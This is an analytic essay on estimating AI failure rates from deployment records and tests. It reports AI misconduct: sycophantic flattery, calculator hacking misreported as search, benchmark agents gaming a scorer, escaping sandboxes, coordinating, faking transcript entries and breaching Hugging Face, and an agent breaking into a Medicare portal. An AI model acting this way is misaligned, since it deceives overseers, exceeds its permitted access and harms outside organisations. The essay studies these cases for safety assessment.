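On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and on 28 April it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version was too sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which OpenAI considered a possible danger to their mental health.

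According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI's offline evaluations did not catch the problem with the update before release. OpenAI told its human testers to focus on tone and style, and their instructions did not explicitly mention sycophancy. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off". But OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one, and users rated the new version well, and OpenAI decided to launch it.

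The A/B test was a small operating record, and it relied on user ratings, which could not detect this fault. People tend to give good ratings to a model that flatters them, so a more serious fault may produce a better result. A larger test with the same ratings would only have made OpenAI more confident.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates within a year of its launch. An assessor who credited "GPT-4o" with a year of use would therefore have combined the records of several versions. When OpenAI brought the earlier version back, its record became relevant again, as happened when airlines returned the A320's elevator computers to older software.

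Frequent changes do less harm to an AI model's record than to an aircraft's, at least for common failures. At a billion conversations every two weeks, ChatGPT would have more than 200 million within three days of an update. Those conversations would cover less varied use than a longer record would, because three days in April contain no school holidays, no elections and no users who have talked to the new version for months.

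### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Conversations with an old model can still help an assessor judge a new one, because the users' messages show the pattern of use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI uses such conversations.

1. They draw conversations at random from the recent use of the old model and remove its last answer.
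2. The new model writes an answer in its place.
3. Another AI model grades the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool or producing forbidden sexual content.
4. The share of bad answers is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, the same grader examines real conversations, and the two rates can be compared.

This is close to running both versions on the same inputs, which is the kind of evidence an assessor needs to say that a replacement is no worse. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5 released between August 2025 and March 2026. For the last version, GPT-5.4, the researchers committed to their forecasts before they looked at the real rates.

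The forecasts were fairly accurate for common failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. OpenAI could also compare the replayed conversations with its usual test of difficult prompts in 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replayed conversations correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

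Some errors were much larger. GPT-5.1 had introduced a behavior that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay and the live service. Even replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 did not reproduce the real rates. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

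The study also tested the simplest forecast from earlier models, which is that the new model will fail as often as the last one did. Replay beat that forecast in 11 of 20 categories for GPT-5.4 but was not better overall, which gives some support to Anthropic's use of experience with prior models. But 11 of the 20 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between versions, and replay was closer in 8 of those 11. The categories are also all known and fairly common misbehaviours, and a forecast of no change cannot predict a new one, such as calculator hacking when it first appeared.

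The rates also varied while the version stayed the same, and for a typical category this variation was larger than the difference between one version and the next. OpenAI changes a model's standing instructions and makes other adjustments while a version is in use, so even one version's record may mix several configurations.

Language models can often recognise tests and may behave better during them, a problem engineers never faced with valves. Replay is harder to recognise than most tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It classified about 99% or more of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. If a model behaves differently in tests, a record of real use is better evidence than a much larger set of test results.

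The method's own checks cannot reveal a kind of misbehaviour that the grader overlooks. The same grader produces both the forecast and the observed rate, so both figures will be too low and the forecast will look accurate. The testers who checked the valve's controller against the designer's own list had the same problem.

OpenAI says the method also cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including one. A service with a billion conversations every two weeks would have about 100 such failures in that time.

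### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A test that asks each question once shows only whether the unwanted behaviour appeared that time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure each question's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. They can ask the question many times and count how often the behaviour appears, or calculate the probability of a particular answer directly from the model. A question with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 will almost always look safe when asked once, but it is 100,000 times as likely to produce the behaviour as a question with a probability of one in a billion.

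They then use the riskiest questions in a small test to forecast how risky the worst question will be in a much larger set.

1. Let p be a question's elicitation probability. They convert it into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests a pattern for the highest scores. The logarithm of the share of questions above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises.
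3. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test.
4. They extend the line to the score that only one question in n exceeds. This is the forecast for the riskiest of n questions.

Each time the number of questions grows tenfold, −ln p for the riskiest question therefore shrinks by the same factor. If the riskiest of 100 questions has an elicitation probability p of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one in 10,000, the factor is two thirds, because 10,000 has four zeros and a million has six.

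| Number of questions | Chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

A tester who asked each of the first 1,000 questions once would almost certainly have a clean record, and the 3/T rule would give an upper bound of 0.3% per question. But the forecast is that a much larger group of users will probably find a question that works one time in 15.

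To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured how likely several Claude models were to reveal how to make them. When they forecast the risk in 90,000 questions from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest question were that close. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the questions instead of only the riskiest, was too low 72% of the time.

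They also tried the method on misaligned actions. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions with a misaligned option, such as avoiding being shut down. The forecasts were again close, but the option a model chooses in an invented scenario may not predict what it does when it can act.

These results support forecasts for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test, but going from 1,000 questions to a billion is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold far beyond the range they tested, but could not check because generating billions of answers would cost too much. They also assume that the questions in use come from the same mix as those in the test. A user who wants a recipe for a poison will change his questions when the first ones fail, so the mix shifts towards questions that work.

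Another approach is to produce examples of the rare behaviour deliberately. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for generating responses that show a given behaviour and that the model might plausibly have written on its own. Developers could study these examples to learn which conditions trigger the behaviour. None of the earlier training methods in the comparison beat a simple one, which samples the model repeatedly to collect real examples and then trains a copy of the model on them. If a behaviour occurs once in 10 million responses, collecting each example takes about 10 million attempts, so the simple method is least practical for the failures that a billion conversations without a failure cannot rule out.

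### Seven hundred agents and one event

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how the models got around the controls separating them from the internet and broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent was a copy of a model working by itself, and its task was to use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. By mistake, some of the tasks were impossible. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they all installed software from the same internal store. One agent with an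 impossible task began leaving messages in the store, and other agents found them.

Over the next five days about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. They worked out within hours how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for ways to deceive it. That effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 agents took part.

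The attack counts as one event, like the three meltdowns at Fukushima, because the agents did not decide separately. A single coordinating agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received work from it, directly or through others. If the first agent had not left its messages, there would probably have been far fewer failures, perhaps none. One event in one test gives an upper bound of 4.7 events per test, which is almost no evidence about how often to expect another. Counting failures by agent gives a rate that looks precise but treats the agents as independent. If OpenAI started 20,000 agents, which is only a guess at what "tens of thousands" means, 700 failures give a rate of 3.5% per agent and an upper bound of about 3.7%.

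The case also adds a cause of dependence that valves and aircraft do not have. Copies of a controller fail together because they all meet the same conditions. These agents also affected each other, so a failure in one copy could spread to copies whose own tasks would not have caused it. An estimate of ρ from single-user chats would be far too low for agents that can communicate.

Ordinary conversations would not have been evidence about this, however many there were, because chats rarely involve impossible hacking tasks, days of unsupervised work and a store shared with hundreds of other agents. An assessor who sorted the conversations by topic would probably not have listed the shared store as a condition, just as nobody listed the GPS signal in Ladkin and Littlewood's example. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took part but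 that the main driver was a research model for internal use only, so the main attacker had no public record.

Less serious events had already pointed to the danger, as they had with the Boeing 737's rudder. According to OpenAI, research models in training runs in May and June had found ways to leave each other messages in the same store and to reach the internet. Axios reports that in one training run, agents learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their tools failed, and were sometimes rewarded for it. An assessor could have learned more about the risk of a breakout from these events than from all the clean conversations with the public models.

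METR's counts are approximate. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis of more than a thousand very long transcripts to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data also lacked a small fraction of the activity. These limitations don't affect the conclusion that the agents under investigation acted together.

### Failures that the developer found months later

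The agents at Hugging Face also tampered with the evidence. About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had replaced it with another. The faking was on a small scale, but it means that the share of failures recognised, d, can depend on the system being assessed, whereas a mechanical part such as a seal cannot alter its own maintenance log.

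Most of the gaps in detection had simpler causes. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week later. Another case took much longer to detect. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and read both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline, based on documents released in the Australian parliament.

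| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the case by this date, after a review of "billions" of agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the government agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | The agency's staff first see the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in the portal |

*OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, from the Romanian news agency Mediafax, dates the discovery to 11 August, 54 days after the event. The Australian systems had not detected the intrusion either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister as saying an investigation would examine why. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

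An assessor who had asked at the end of July for a list of government websites that OpenAI's agents had broken into would have received an empty list. The correction for missed failures assumes that a fixed share of failures is recognised, but here the share depends on how long ago the failures happened. The assessor could reasonably leave the most recent months out of the record, or treat them as unchecked, until the developer has finished reviewing its logs.

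That may take a long time. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents and expects to spend months on about 50 petabytes of data. Someone who knew only of the Hugging Face attack in late July knew of less than 1% of the affected organisations. Some agents only got past a paywall, so 1% is not an estimate of d for attacks like the one on Hugging Face, but nobody could have justified a value close to 100%.

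Faster monitoring helps only if it classifies events correctly. When another OpenAI agent got around its network restrictions on 20 September, the monitoring system detected it after about 15 minutes, according to Mediafax. But OpenAI also found earlier cases whose seriousness the system had underrated. Sometimes an agent had reached an outside service without getting the information it was seeking, and under OpenAI's procedures this counted as a failed attempt to get out. General Motors lost track of its ignition switch problem through a similar mistake, when it recorded an event under the wrong description.

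In other cases the detector was not running. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that block attempts to get help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these did not cover the platforms on which Anthropic collects human feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Counting those exchanges as clean because no classifier raised an alarm would give an upper bound of 2.3 failures per 100 million exchanges. The classifiers checked none of them, so the correct exposure for the classifiers is zero. In the same document, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low".

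A developer can often do better by checking a small part of the record thoroughly. Suppose it examines 1,000 conversations from each of the 1,000 kinds of use, a million in total, with a method that catches every failure. If it finds none and ρ is 0.01, the upper bound is 12.6 failures per million conversations. Examining all billion conversations just as thoroughly would lower the bound only to 3.3. The thousandfold increase in work improves the bound by a factor of less than four because conversations of the same kind provide overlapping evidence. For failures that users do not notice, only the conversations examined provide evidence.

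### Whether other developers' records help

Several companies have widely used models, so an assessor might want to add those models' clean records to the record of the model she is judging. Two studies of wrong answers give some idea of how much different models share weaknesses.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 exam questions, each with ten possible answers. All 37 were wrong on 160 questions. If each model had a 50% chance of error on every question, independently of the others, the chance that all 37 would get a given question wrong would be less than one in 100 billion. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others, 36 did. Such agreement may mean that the official answer is wrong, but an error in the official answer is less likely to explain questions on which the models chose different wrong answers.

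*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two related models from Meta agreed 97% of the time. A model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed more than 99.8% of the time, although neither company had publicly stated any direct connection between them. Pairs of accurate models agreed more often than pairs of weak ones, which suggests that shared errors will not disappear as models improve. The results also fit the experiment in which AI coding agents from several companies made the same two mistakes about circles.

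A shared wrong answer in an exam does not show that two models would both help with a poison or both break out of a test. Neither study gives a value of ρ that an assessor could use for a rare harm, but both make it hard to assume that models from different companies fail independently.

Shared weaknesses can make the other records more or less useful, depending on how she wants to use them. If she wants to predict how one model will behave in uses where only a competitor's model has a record, shared weaknesses make that record more relevant, because the two models resemble copies of one design. They make it less useful if she wants to count each developer's model as a separate sound design, as in the rule of succession. With five models and an assumed correlation of 0.5 between them, the design effect is 3, so the five count as fewer than two independent models.

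Shared weaknesses cause the most trouble when one model checks another. OpenAI's forecasts rely on a GPT-5 model to grade the answers of GPT-5.4, and developers cannot examine millions of conversations without some help of this kind. A grader that shares the mistakes of the model it examines will pass them as correct, so the record will look clean. A developer can measure part of the problem by having people check a random sample of the conversations the grader passed. If they found no missed failures in 3,000 such conversations, the 3/T rule would give an upper bound of 0.1%, or 1,000 per million, on the share of passed conversations that contain a failure. That is far above any of the bounds in the earlier table.
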